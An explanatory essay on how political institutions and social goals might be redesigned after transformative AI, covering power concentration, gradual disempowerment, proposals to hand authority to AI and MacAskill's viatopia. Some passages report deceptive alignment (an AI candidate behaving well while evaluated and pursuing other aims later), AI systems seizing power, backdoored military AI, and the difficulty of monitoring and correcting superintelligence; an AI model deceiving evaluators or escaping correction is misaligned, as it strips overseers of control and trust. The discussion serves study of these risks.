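# Redesigning political institutions and social goals after transformative AI

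## What transformative AI would unsettle in today's institutions

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes society on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution. The term describes AI's effect on society, so a system could qualify without resembling a human mind. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is defined by ability instead, and roughly means AI that matches people across a wide range of mental tasks. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) sets the threshold at outperforming 90 per cent of skilled adults on such tasks. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans in every domain. An AI system is aligned if it pursues the aims people intended it to have.

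An institution is a lasting set of rules and bodies that shapes how people decide and act together, such as a parliament, a court or a market. Institutions often change gradually without anyone planning it. In institutional redesign, people deliberately replace or rebuild the rules, as the drafters of a constitution do. They may also reconsider societal goals, the ends that a society's institutions pursue officially or in practice, such as economic growth or national security.

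Some writers hold that a redesign for transformative AI would be premature until societies improve their forecasting capacity and coordination capacity. Forecasting capacity is the ability to predict developments and the effects of decisions well enough to act on the predictions. Coordination capacity is the ability of people, firms and states to find and keep agreements that benefit them all. Judging whether a redesign would be premature requires some idea of what it would have to deal with, which can be found by examining the conditions that present institutions depend on.

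### Assumptions behind present institutions

Rulers have so far needed large numbers of people. Drawing on historical work by Charles Tilly and other scholars, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that states rely on their citizens for labour, taxes and soldiers, which keeps states responsive to human interests even where voting does not. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that even a dictator needs supporters to run the administration and prevent uprisings, and those supporters can desert. Police robots and AI officials that obeyed every order would remove this check on the dictator's power.

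In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, the Oxford economist Carvalho (2025) argues that elites will have an incentive to undo reforms such as public education once production and military power no longer depend on the size of a country's population. He presents this as a tail risk, unlikely but with very grave consequences. He also names empathy and national identity, alongside mutual dependence, as foundations of democratic institutions. Democratic rights therefore rest only partly on the need for workers and soldiers, and nobody knows how well empathy and national identity would sustain them without that need.

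Taxes and welfare depend on wages. Workers pay income tax and social contributions from their wages, and pensions and unemployment insurance rely on most adults earning a wage for most of their lives. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect that if labour's share of income shrank, most income would go to the owners of capital and land unless governments redistributed it. Ownership is already more unequal than income, and people without property would find it harder to regain influence through work. Governments could tax capital instead, but they would then depend for revenue on a fairly small group of owners with the motive and the means to resist.

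Legislatures assume that the world changes slowly enough for them to debate a law and see what it does before amending it. MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI could fit a century of technological progress into a decade. They estimate that human research effort grows by less than 5 per cent a year. In March 2025 they estimated that AI research effort was growing about 25-fold a year, because the available computing hardware grew 2.5-fold and the efficiency of the models tenfold. Once AI research effort rivals human research effort, total research effort grows at close to the AI rate.

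To show what faster progress would mean for governments, MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the twentieth century happening ten times as fast. The Cuban missile crisis then lasts 31 hours, and the end of the European empires produces thirty new states with written constitutions within a year. Human thought and official timetables do not speed up to match. In 2020 the United States Food and Drug Administration held a key meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine almost a month after the trial results came out, possibly because it must announce such meetings at least 15 days in advance. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the acceleration to be uneven, with mathematics and computer science speeding up far more than drug development, which has to wait for experiments. They also expect AI advisers to help decision-makers keep up to some extent.

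Giving every voter an equal vote assumes that voters can't be copied. Digital minds, meaning AI systems or other software that may have experiences and interests of their own, could be, and thirty doublings would turn one voter into more than a billion. MacAskill and Moorhouse observe that "one AI instance, one vote" would give most political power to whichever digital beings copied themselves fastest. Denying all of them a vote is also a problem if some of them have moral standing, and there is no agreed test for that. Commercial pressure makes the evidence less reliable, because companies can profit both from AI companions that act as if they had feelings and from AI workers that deny having any.

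### Five matters a redesign would have to settle

Each of these assumptions, if it failed, would leave a question for the designers of new institutions. A further question arises because the designers will make mistakes. People can correct bad rules today partly because officials defect, generations succeed one another and rival states do better. AI could weaken all of these correctives. A redesign would therefore have to settle five matters:

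1. Command of force. Who gives orders to armed machines, and who can stop an unlawful order when there are no human soldiers to refuse it?
2. Distribution of income. What entitles people to a share of output when wages no longer provide one, and what stops the owners of capital from withdrawing it?
3. Speed of decision. Which decisions may officials or AI systems take faster than a legislature can debate them, and who reviews those decisions afterwards?
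4. Membership. Who has rights and a vote, do digital minds have either, and how do the rules count copies?
5. Revision. How can people change the new rules, and how do they keep that power if machines enforce them?

The answer to one of these questions can change the answer to another. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that granting AI systems property and political rights might speed up a loss of human control, since the systems would start from a stronger position. But it might also give them less reason to deceive people or seize power, because they could pursue their aims openly.

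### How power could concentrate

A small group could gain control by force. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe several ways of capturing an automated army, including political subversion, a cyber-attack, and hidden instructions that an insider plants in the software. Sitting leaders could use such an army against their own constitution. A company at the technological frontier might build a new force if robot factories could expand quickly enough.

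Control could also come through markets. Carvalho imagines governments that want growth and face pressure from foreign rivals exempting AI companies from ordinary regulation. The companies then absorb much of the energy and logistics industries and merge into the security state. They could then carry out the equivalent of a national strike against a country by cutting off its access to AI. The companies would lose this power if they failed to stay ahead and latecomers could cheaply copy the best systems. Carvalho's argument about elites who no longer need workers would still hold, since it does not depend on who owns the best model.

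Differences in ordinary growth rates can open large gaps between economies, but this takes a long time. If the American economy had grown by 1.5 per cent a year from 1950 to 2020 instead of about 3 per cent, it would have ended up roughly the size of Germany's. MacAskill and Moorhouse use a simple example to show how a head start alone could also open a large gap if growth kept accelerating. In their example, two economies follow the same curve, e^(t²), where t is time, but one is a single period ahead, so its size is e^((t+1)²). Dividing the leader's size by the follower's means subtracting the exponents, and (t+1)² − t² = 2t + 1, so the leader is e^(2t+1) times as large.

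| Time t | Follower, e^(t²) | Leader, e^((t+1)²) | Ratio, e^(2t+1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| 1 | 2.7 | 55 | about 20 |
| 2 | 55 | 8,103 | about 150 |

Under exponential growth, e^t, the same head start would keep the ratio of leader to follower at 2.7 permanently. With accelerating growth, the ratio keeps rising even though the follower takes the same path as the leader, only later.

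MacAskill and Moorhouse call this a toy model. It has no trade, no copying of technology and no limit on resources, and a "period" has no set length in years. A follower that could buy or steal the leader's methods would not stay a full period behind. The example still shows that equal opportunity to grow does not safeguard against domination when growth accelerates, which matters for any plan that leaves the distribution of income to the market.

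MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest, however, that if the gains were large enough, leaders might care more about managing the transition well than about increasing their own share. They also cite evidence that rising incomes make democratisation more likely, though those incomes mostly rose in economies that still needed workers.

### Gradual disempowerment

People can lose power gradually without anyone seizing it. Kulveit and colleagues call this gradual disempowerment. AI replaces human labour and thought step by step, and human influence over the economy, culture and the state shrinks with each step. For example, a firm automates its accounts department because a competitor has done so, or a ministry hands benefit decisions to software that makes fewer errors than its clerks. Each choice may be sensible by itself, and voters and customers may welcome it, but together the choices remove the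 reliance on people that had kept the economy, culture and the state tied to human interests.

The losses reinforce one another. People with economic power can shape culture and law, which in turn affect the economy, so a public that loses influence in one domain is less able to defend itself in the others. Kulveit and colleagues believe the outcome could be permanent. Competition makes it hard for any one firm or state to hold back, so MacAskill and Moorhouse think the process might continue to its end whether or not it leaves people better off.

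*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of this and a similar scenario, points out that such accounts assume AI keeps progressing without interruption while people gradually lose power. But advanced AI needs chip factories, power grids, investors and a working legal order. If decaying economic and political institutions damaged these, AI progress might stall before people had lost all their power. People would then have time to react, though in a badly weakened society.

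### How lock-in could follow

Lock-in occurs when a set of rules, rulers or values becomes nearly impossible to change. Past regimes found it hard to achieve because supporters waver, grow old and die. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe how a regime that relied on AI could store a copy of a perfectly loyal model and keep replacing its workforce with fresh copies. Surveillance and reliable lie detection would help it find dissenters. Technology that shapes preferences could let parents, or a state, fix the beliefs of the next generation. A single world government would also face no rival state whose success might discredit it.

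Automated soldiers and officials can preserve a ruler's values only if they reliably hold those values, and in March 2025 MacAskill and Moorhouse wrote that no widely accepted method for aligning advanced AI existed. A ruler who relied on such systems without one might lose control to them instead. Success in alignment research would reduce that danger but also make it easier for a ruler to lock in their values deliberately, so it would not settle who should command the systems.

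Some of the same tools would serve good purposes. Surveillance can expose a group that is planning a coup or a biological attack. Two states could bind their automated armies to a treaty in a way that each can verify, which would make them much better able to coordinate. MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that the parties could make such a commitment last indefinitely, even if both came to regret it. Exit clauses therefore become more important as people get better at keeping agreements.

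### The case that AI is a normal social technology

An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University argues that AI belongs to a "Long Industrial Revolution" that began two centuries ago, and is not a sudden break. It classes large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, as a social technology, meaning a systematic way of reorganising relationships among people, like markets, bureaucracies and democracy. All of these work by simplifying. A price compresses what buyers and sellers need to know about a product, a census turns a population into figures that officials can use, and a language model does something similar to an enormous body of text. On this view, it is a category error to regard a language model as a self-motivated agent in the making.

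If that is right, redesign looks more like earlier work on factory law, civil services and mass schooling than like founding a new order. The essay also gives a practical reason for caution. Developers train statistical models to do well on average, which makes them do worse in rare or new situations and for groups that the training data represent poorly. A government that replaced its officials with such models could fail people whose cases are unusual.

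The essay predicts that AI will relieve some problems, worsen others and create new ones. It calls for broad social and political coordination of the kind that accompanied earlier stages of industrialisation. Carvalho recalls that industrialisation destroyed older ways of life and that advanced economies built welfare states to stave off revolution. Workers had bargaining power because they could threaten revolution, and full automation might take that power away.

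The two camps therefore disagree more about how much human work AI will replace than about what AI is. AI can make wages and conscript armies unnecessary whether or not it has intentions. If it mostly changes how people work together, existing parliaments and tax systems can adapt as they have before, and ordinary reform can address the five matters above. If it replaces most workers and soldiers, the comparison with earlier social technologies fails on the most important point, because all of those needed people to operate them.

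### How near transformative AI is

Forecasters in early 2025 disagreed about when transformative AI would arrive. In January 2025, Carvalho reported an expectation that AGI would arrive in under five years. Two months later, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* judged it more likely than not that AI would set off a runaway acceleration of research this century, possibly within a decade. It also allowed that AI might turn out to be only as important as the personal computer or the internet. The paper cited Metaculus, a website that pools its users' forecasts, where the median date for the first general AI system was mid-2030 as of February 2025. To count, a system has to pass a range of mental and robotic tests, including a two-hour conversation in which expert questioners try to expose it as a machine. A system that passed would not be transformative immediately, because armies, firms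 and ministries would still have to adopt it.

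## Proposals for who should govern

Proposals for governing a society with transformative AI differ mainly in how much authority they leave with people. The most cautious keep elected governments and markets, and adjust taxes and competition law. Others create new human-run institutions to oversee AI, or make AI systems part of the separation of powers. The biggest change is handover, which gives aligned AI systems lasting authority over political decisions or armed force.

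### Markets and redistribution

The case for keeping today's institutions draws on two theorems of welfare economics. According to the first, competitive markets without market failures reach a Pareto-efficient outcome, in which nobody can gain unless someone else loses. According to the second, a government can reach any efficient outcome by redistributing wealth and then letting people trade, again under idealised conditions. Governments would therefore have three jobs: preventing any one firm from owning the only superintelligence, taxing activities by the amount of harm they do to third parties, and redistributing income.

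This approach depends mainly on redistribution, because an efficient outcome can be terrible for almost everyone. Suppose 100 people each produce and earn one unit. AI then raises total output to 1,000 units, wages fall to zero, and one owner receives everything. The outcome is Pareto-efficient, since feeding the other 99 would leave the owner with less. A tax of 20 per cent of output, shared equally, gives each person two units, twice what they used to earn. If output grows tenfold again, the same tax gives each of them twenty. Supporters therefore think that existing tax and welfare systems might scale with growth, and that no one would need to design a new social order. Some regard the approach as a route to viatopia, MacAskill's name for an intermediate state of society that is on track for a near-best future.

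This proposal deals best with income, one of the five matters that a redesign has to settle. It still needs a government that can make the owner pay the tax. The 99 in the example earn no wages and produce nothing the owner wants, so they have no work to withhold. Their claim rests on their votes and on the state's willingness to enforce the tax, so the proposal relies on someone else to settle who commands armed machines. It also needs competition authorities to act before a leading firm's head start becomes decisive, although competition cases can take years. Markets also have no rule for deciding who counts as a member. An AI system that could own property and copy itself might end up holding much of the economy without having a vote.

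Tax rates are easier to revise because legislatures can change them every year, and governments already know how to run a tax system. If AI replaces human work slowly or only in part, these advantages may be enough.

### A citizens' council that chooses AI constitutions

Developers already write rules for AI systems that work inside governments. An AI constitution is a document that sets out the values and instructions a developer trains its model to follow. Anthropic publishes one for its Claude models. In *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, Frazier (2026) objects that no formal democratic process oversees these documents and proposes a People's AI Constitution Council for the United States.

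The council would consist of 100 randomly selected people, who would serve two-year terms after a three-month briefing on AI. They would select three constitutions from those submitted by AI companies, universities, non-profit organisations and any member of the public who gathered 100,000 electronic signatures. The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) would check the submissions for gaps and risks and evaluate how models trained on them behave. A company would have to train its models on one of the three selected constitutions to win federal contracts covered by the rule. It could refuse and sell to other customers, but Frazier expects few companies to give up the government's business, and he thinks large private buyers would come to prefer the approved models too.

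*Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* (2026), an essay critical of the AI industry, describes an earlier public consultation, in which Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans for their views on Claude's constitution. Anthropic remained free to ignore the answers. Frazier's council would have purchasing power behind it, but only while companies valued their federal contracts, and a developer that earned nearly all its income elsewhere could give them up.

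Random selection makes the council hard to capture through elections or donations, but 100 people is a small sample. A group that makes up 1 per cent of the population would have no members on the council in about 37 per cent of purely random draws (0.99 to the power of 100). Frazier wants the council to be representative, which would require quotas, and someone would have to choose which characteristics the quotas cover. The experts who prepare the briefings would also have considerable influence. Frazier would draw them from government and industry, so the companies that the council supervises would help to train its members.

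Revision is the best-developed part of the plan. Each constitution would stay in force for two years, subject to review, and the next council could keep, amend or replace it. This two-year cycle is slow compared with AI progress but faster than most constitutional amendment. CAISI could call the council back earlier if AI capabilities made the text outdated. Frazier's sketch doesn't address income, and it affects the command of force only indirectly. If the rule covered military contracts, the council would help decide which orders a military AI refuses, but the president and the generals would still give the orders.

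### AI systems as a fourth power

Frazier treats AI as something the government buys. Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026) argue in *The Digital Gorilla* that treating AI this way, as a product, a platform or infrastructure, has produced contradictory law. They compare it with the early regulation of Bitcoin, which American tax authorities treated as property, one regulator treated as a commodity and another treated as potentially a security. They see a similar weakness in the European Union's AI Act, which sorts AI systems largely by how people use them, so scrutiny often comes after developers have made the important design choices.

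They propose to treat some advanced AI systems as a fourth actor in society, alongside the people, the state and enterprises. They then trace how five kinds of power move among the four:

- economic power, over resources;
- epistemic power, over what people can know;
- narrative power, over the stories through which people understand events;
- authoritative power, over binding decisions;
- physical power.

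With such a map, lawmakers could see where AI had upset an older balance of power, for example where a company's model had taken over decisions that a public agency used to make. The remedy borrows from the separation of powers and federalism. Many centres of authority would check one another, and no single regulator would control AI.

The proposal's claim is about what AI systems do. They screen job applicants, approve loans and direct what people read, and they can do this without being conscious or legal persons. This makes the proposal easier to reconcile with the Knight First Amendment Institute's view of AI as a social technology, since companies and ministries also wield power without having minds.

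A separation of powers, however, requires the powers to be independent of each other. An AI system that does whatever its developer wants strengthens the developer, so counting it as a fourth actor would count one company twice. A system independent enough to check its developer would hold authority of its own, which is a limited form of handover. The framework can describe both situations, but designers would still have to choose between them.

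The proposal is most useful for addressing gradual losses of power, because it tracks influence over knowledge and culture as well as over votes and money. It leaves partly open who counts as a member, since being an actor in this sense doesn't bring rights or a vote. Parra-Orlandoni and her co-authors also assume a liberal democracy with a market economy, where courts and legislatures can already restrain the powerful. A state that had automated its army would need another way to preserve that restraint.

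### The case for handover

Supporters of handover want to give AI systems authority because they expect aligned systems to serve human interests. Successionists, by contrast, want AI to replace humans as rulers even at humans' expense. Supporters of handover usually start from a liberal view of the state as a provider of services such as public order, coordination and redistribution. They argue that if machines provided these services better than officials do, insisting on human officials would make people worse off for the sake of pride.

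Some advocates of AI government compare it to self-driving cars, according to Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*. Once statistics show that the cars are safer than human drivers, people have good reason to drive less. But everyone agrees that crashes are bad, and anyone can count them. Citizens disagree about what a good government would achieve, so no comparable record could show that an AI system governs better. Citizens also can't leave a government as easily as a passenger can get out of a car.

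#### Armed AI systems loyal to democracy

The most modest kind of handover concerns soldiers. A president who wants to become a dictator today needs soldiers who will obey, and many of them believe in democracy. Once machines replace the soldiers, whoever commands the machines can stage a coup. Dean Ball, who leads OpenAI's strategic futures team, shares this premise in *These Parchment Barriers* (2026), although he opposes handover. He regards concentration of power as the largest long-run risk from AI. He adds that a state could draw its revenue from data centres, and so would not need its citizens' consent to fight or to raise taxes.

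Dividing the command offers limited protection. If the president, the Speaker of the House and the Joint Chiefs of Staff all had to approve an order, they could agree to rule together. A system in which a majority of voters approved each order with personal cryptographic keys would be hard to build and probably far too slow in an attack. Defenders of handover therefore propose training military AI systems to be loyal to democracy itself, so that they would refuse an unlawful order from anyone. They argue that societies already rely on the convictions of armed people to protect their constitutions, and would now rely on those of machines instead.

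Of all the proposals, this one gives the most direct answer to who can stop an unlawful order. But it depends heavily on how democracy is defined. After a disputed election, the machines would have to decide which candidate was the lawful president. Human soldiers face the same problem, but they can disagree and desert one at a time. Thousands of copies of one model would probably all reach the same conclusion, even if it was mistaken.

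Constitutional amendments are also difficult to handle. If the machines had a fixed idea of democracy, they might resist a later amendment that gave digital minds the vote. If they accepted any properly passed amendment, a faction that took control of the amendment process would also control the army.

#### An AI system that stands for president

Even if loyal machines protected an election, the winner could still be dishonest. Candidates might use AI to write extremely persuasive propaganda and, once elected, enrich their friends while giving everyone else just enough to keep them quiet. A constitutional amendment could go further and allow an AI system to run for president. Defenders of this proposal imagine a candidate that cannot lie, has no wants of its own, knows when to seek advice, and has policies closer to the voter's than any rival's. They argue that someone who chooses presidents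 for their competence and character would have no good reason to reject such a candidate.

The thought experiment takes the AI candidate's aims for granted, though voters would find these hardest to learn. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) discusses earlier research on deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well while people evaluate it and pursues other aims afterwards. An AI candidate would know that voters were evaluating it during the campaign, and could deceive them in this way. Human candidates deceive voters too, but they depend on staff who may leak or resign, whereas an AI president could fill its offices with copies of itself. Those copies could examine thousands of decisions at once, which would largely solve the problem of speed inside the executive but make it harder for Congress and the courts to keep up.

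Voters could still remove the AI president in regular elections, provided it left office when it lost. Elections would also answer a standard objection to rule by experts. Rost cites the philosopher David Estlund, who calls it a fallacy to infer that someone has a right to rule because they know more. An AI president would get its authority from the voters, so the objection applies fully only to an AI system that took or kept power on the grounds that it knew best.

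#### A parliament of personal delegates

In another version of handover, each citizen has their own AI delegate, rather than one system governing everyone. The delegate is trained on essays the citizen has written, answers to a questionnaire, or the name of a favourite commentator and a list of points on which the citizen disagrees with them. It reads every bill, negotiates with other people's delegates and votes as the citizen would if they had far more time and information. Citizens can overrule their delegates and vote directly.

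The idea addresses an old dilemma. Elected representatives can be corrupt or out of touch, but few citizens have time to study legislation. In California, where voters decide many measures directly, interest groups can hide a large subsidy for themselves in a measure with an appealing title, but a tireless delegate would find it.

Because each vote belongs to a person, copying a delegate would not give anyone an extra vote. Citizens can simply overrule a delegate to correct it, though they might do so less often as the bargains grew more complicated. If a few companies supplied the models behind most delegates, a small hidden bias could shift many votes in the same direction. Delegates could also fill the gap Frazier leaves on income by bargaining over taxes and transfers, but an army would still have to enforce what they agreed.

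### The dispute of late 2026

Arguments about handover moved from specialist forums into the press in the autumn of 2026. Ball gave a lecture at Harvard on 22 October and adapted it as an essay on OpenAI's website, *The Silent Consensus*, which presents his own views, not the company's. The title refers to the assumption that human primacy will end, which he finds common in the AI industry but seldom stated.

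Ball thinks competition could bring about this handover, much as in gradual disempowerment, because owners have a strong incentive to stop managing a company once human managers only slow down its AI systems. The handover could therefore happen even if its supporters persuaded no one. People might then live very well if the machines cared about them, or they might become irrelevant.

Citing unnamed people familiar with internal discussions, Mills reported on 25 November that some Anthropic employees had come to agree that humanity would, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. She also collected earlier remarks by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. In February he said that society would want to turn "life-critical" decisions over to AI, and in 2024 he described a possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think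 is worth rewarding in humans. He also said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions.

Amodei answered the same day in a post that NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'* reproduces. He called turning over governance to AI "a terrible idea". He wrote that autocrats have always claimed to decide better and faster than democracies, and that even if they were right, efficiency would not justify giving up legitimacy and self-determination. He distinguished governing from particular tasks, such as driving a car or designing a drug, which he has mixed views about automating. He also accused some rival executives of repeating slogans about human control while selling much the same products.

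The distinction is clear at the extremes but less clear for the economy that Amodei sketched in 2024, in which AI systems would decide who receives resources. That task sounds economic, but it is among the main things governments do and can settle a political question. Amodei offered this economy as one possibility and suggested that the AI systems' judgements might derive from human values, so the sketch does not show that he favours handover.

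*Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* makes a different complaint, that a legitimate democratic process would begin by asking whether anyone should build such AI at all. The essay quotes Amodei as saying that representative governments might one day contribute to Claude's constitution, but that he would not do this yet because legislatures are so slow. It also quotes his suggestion of joint oversight by several elected governments, which he thought would take years to arrange. Because legislatures move more slowly than AI developers, the developers remain in charge in the meantime, whatever their leaders believe about democracy.

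### Whether people can keep control

Executives at other companies also rejected handing society over to superintelligent AI. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote on 22 November that society should not accept it, in a post quoted in TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence*. He found it hard to imagine people controlling a system a thousand times more capable than themselves, and thought a better outcome would probably require the whole industry to leave its default path. In a follow-up quoted in ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026), he pointed to a proposal by Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, that developers devote the vast majority of their computing power to serving people rather than to AI that improves itself. The proposal would slow the loss of control, but Wang does not say in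 these posts who would enforce it.

OpenAI's leaders have taken a similar position. Mills quotes its chief executive, Sam Altman, as wanting people "to have the agency over the future". On 30 November he and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed that developers agree to limit how intelligent AI may become relative to humans, according to a brief mention in *We Did Warn You* (2026), a satirical blog post.

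Researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI also want people to stay in control. Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, has disavowed the silent consensus. Boaz Barak, a researcher at OpenAI, hopes that aligned AI systems can help people monitor other systems and keep misaligned ones too weak to endanger the world. This requires monitoring to improve at least as fast as the systems being monitored. Barak thinks it won't on the current path, and he knows of no good way to set or enforce a limit on the pace of progress. Some critics of handing control to AI conclude that the only dependable alternative is not to build superintelligence.

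*Keeping AI agents under control doesn't seem very hard* (2025) is more optimistic. It argues that many of the methods employers have long used to manage workers whose interests differ from their own would also work on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. People would set strategy and the agents would do routine work, so firms would not have to choose between control and competitiveness. But when the author used a coding agent that asked permission before running risky commands, the author often didn't understand the requests, grew tired of them and gave blanket approval for many common ones. The author still expects other methods of supervision to work better than constant requests for permission.

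The Straits Times' *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI* gives reasons to expect the same in more serious settings. Military software can shorten the time between finding a target and striking it from hours to seconds, which leaves an officer little time to judge. People also trust machines too readily. In an experiment at Volvo Cars, almost 30 per cent of participants let a semi-autonomous car drive into an object on the road. When something goes wrong, the person who gave the final approval may take the blame for a system they had no realistic chance of controlling. A law that merely requires human approval could therefore make people responsible for decisions that machines still make in practice.

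Ball would go further than better supervision. He calls his position "human chauvinism", the view that people are entitled to go on directing civilisation because they built it. The Harvard Salient's *Dean Ball and the “Human Chauvinism” Trap of AI*, a hostile account of his Harvard lecture, reports that he would restrict some knowledge of AI to a trusted few and might accept nationalising the industry. It objects that this could create a government-backed monopoly and that Ball offers little idea of the good life people would be preserving. If the report is accurate, his remedy poses some of the danger described in *These Parchment Barriers*, because the trusted few would control technology that lets them govern without needing everyone else's consent.

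### Rost's test of superintelligent authority

Rost asks whether a superintelligence could hold even a limited public office, with binding authority over a defined task. Democracies already delegate such tasks to unelected bodies, including central banks and constitutional courts. This works because legislators can follow what a central bank does, judge the results and take its powers back. Rost argues that theories of government assume cognitive comparability, meaning that rulers and ruled have roughly similar mental abilities. A superintelligence would understand the legislators far better than they understood it.

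He sets out six conditions and treats each as necessary, so that failing one is enough to reject a proposal.

| Condition | Question | Rost's finding for a superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Does it have a right to rule, beyond being more capable? | Structural failure that needs new political theory |
| Accountability | Can people see its reasons, demand a justification and impose penalties? | Not among the structural failures |
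| Corrigibility | Can human institutions correct it or shut it down? | Not among the structural failures |
| Non-domination | Can the people it governs contest and restrain it? | Structural failure that needs new political theory |
| Subsidiarity | Does it act only where lower levels of government cannot? | Structural failure that better design might repair |
| Resilience | Does the arrangement degrade gracefully under stress? | Structural failure that better design might repair |

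The problem with legitimacy comes from public reason, the philosopher John Rawls's requirement that governments justify their power in terms all reasonable citizens can accept. Citizens cannot accept or reject reasons they cannot follow. Under the philosopher Joseph Raz's less demanding standard, an authority is legitimate if obeying it helps people do what they already have reason to do. Citizens could judge this from an AI system's record without understanding its reasoning. But they would still need to recognise a good record, and a sufficiently capable system might be the only one able to assess its own work.

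Philip Pettit's principle of non-domination holds that people are unfree if someone has the uncontrolled capacity to interfere with them, even if that person never uses it. Under this principle, citizens governed by a perfectly kind superintelligence would still be unfree unless they could effectively restrain it. Subsidiarity, the principle that decisions should be made at the most local level that can handle them well, is a problem because there is always a case for widening the mandate of a system that does everything better. Writing firm limits into the mandate could help.

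Accountability and corrigibility are also in doubt. Rost considers it an open research question whether anyone can build a system that accepts correction when it could resist. He also finds that the conditions stop working as separate safeguards, because each depends on people's ability to oversee the system. If a central bank misleads the legislature, a court can still restrain it. But if nobody can tell whether a superintelligence has misled them, the court can't restrain it any more than the legislature can.

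Requiring all six conditions is strict, and Rost concedes that existing unelected bodies don't meet them perfectly. His verdict also applies less strongly to some kinds of handover. A personal delegate need not be superintelligent, and its owner can overrule it. Citizens can judge an army's loyalty to democracy partly by whether elections take place and the losers leave office, which requires much less understanding than judging an AI president's economic policy. The army still fails Pettit's standard if citizens cannot restrain it, but so does a human president whose automated soldiers obey every order. Handover looks worst when compared with a government that citizens can still remove, and the argument for it depends on whether such a government could survive once its soldiers were machines.

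## Proposals for what society should aim at, and two governments that changed their goals

Choosing who governs doesn't settle what they should aim for, since an elected parliament, a citizens' council and an AI president could all pursue economic growth, equality or the happiness of their citizens. Writers disagree about how much a society should decide about its goals in advance. Some would design an ideal society and work towards it, while others would deal with problems as they arise. MacAskill would aim for viatopia, an intermediate state that leaves a society on track for a near-best future. The governments of Bhutan and Wales have already replaced their official goals, and their experience gives some idea of what such a change can do.

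### Utopian design and piecemeal reform

Utopian designers first describe the ideal society and then work out the steps that lead to it. This gives reformers a standard for choosing between conflicting measures, but the standard is only as good as the ideal. MacAskill (2026), in *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, notes that many of the utopias imagined since Plato's *Republic* look dystopian to modern readers. Each generation was confident in its vision, and its descendants found the mistakes obvious. He expects our own descendants to feel the same about any utopia we design now.

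The philosopher Karl Popper made the classic case for piecemeal reform in the 1940s, arguing that governments should fix the most urgent problems one at a time and learn from the results. A government can see roughly what a change to unemployment insurance did if it changes nothing else, but if it rebuilds the whole economy at once, nobody can tell which measure caused which effect. Popper also thought that people who would never agree on an ideal society could often agree that hunger or unemployment was an evil. A plan for a whole society also needs a strong central power to carry it out and takes decades, by which time the people in charge may want something else.

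The futurist Kevin Kelly calls a similar outlook protopianism. MacAskill compares it to a hill-climbing algorithm, a search method that always takes a small step upwards. The method makes steady progress but can get stuck at the top of a low hill, because reaching a higher one would mean going down first. Gradual disempowerment could happen this way, since every step towards it might look like an improvement.

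Popper's method also requires time to observe results and the power to undo mistakes. Supporters can cite China's gradual economic reforms after 1978, when officials had years to watch the results. If AI compressed decades of change into a few years, governments would have less time to observe, and some mistakes might be permanent. But faster change also strengthens Popper's point about ignorance, because it makes the effects of a grand design harder to predict.

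### Viatopia

MacAskill thinks piecemeal reform is insufficient because the transition to superintelligence would bring many huge problems at once, and reformers would need some way to rank them. His main example is the pace of AI. A government could speed AI up to cure diseases and create abundance sooner, or slow it down and invest in wisdom, security and the ability to coordinate. Someone who dealt with the most urgent problem first might speed AI up for the cures, and might lose much larger long-term benefits as a result.

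His alternative is to seek a good position from which to choose a destination later. A teenager with no idea of a career can still see that a good education will keep options open, and lost travellers can climb to higher ground before they know which way to go. The philosopher John Rawls used the term "primary goods" for things that rational people want whatever else they want, such as health and freedom of thought. MacAskill proposes an equivalent for societies and suggests five:

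- plentiful material goods;
- advanced science and technology;
- enough coordination to prevent wars and other contests in which the losses outweigh the gains;
- the means to benefit from trade;
- a very small chance of catastrophe.

A society would also need to be able to steer its own course. MacAskill proposes preserving a wide range of possible futures and encouraging people to reflect on their values. He also proposes arranging public deliberation so that better arguments win over time, designing decision procedures that help people achieve what they value, and making these structures hard to overturn. He calls the list provisional.

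#### What counts as on track

MacAskill formally defines a viatopia as a society whose expected value is at least half that of a guaranteed "best feasible outcome". Expected value is the average value of the possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. The best feasible outcome is one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, as a highly intelligent and well-informed observer would judge it today.

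Suppose the best feasible outcome is worth 100 and human extinction is worth 0. A society with a 60 per cent chance of an outcome worth 90 and a 40 per cent chance of extinction has an expected value of 54 and qualifies. A society certain to survive and reach an outcome worth 40 does not qualify. If the first society's risk were instead split into a 30 per cent chance of extinction and a 10 per cent chance of a tyranny worth −100, its expected value would fall to 44 and it would no longer qualify.

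Many people would prefer the safe society to the one that meets the definition. MacAskill's list of goods includes very low catastrophic risk, so he doesn't recommend the gamble, but the definition alone allows it. The definition fits his belief that survival is only part of what matters. According to *Summary of William MacAskill's "Better Futures"* (Brobin, 2026), he thinks the best possible future is a very narrow target. On that view, a safe and pleasant society could still miss most of what it might have achieved.

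#### Objections to viatopia

In a reply to MacAskill's essay, David Mathers asked why people who are bad at describing utopia would be better at describing viatopia. The problem is serious because, as the worked example shows, the observer has to put a value on outcomes that nobody can yet describe. The list of societal goods avoids some of this difficulty, because people with very different ideals can agree that they want to avoid a catastrophe. They would find it harder to agree on how much safety to trade for abundance, because that requires some view of where society should end up.

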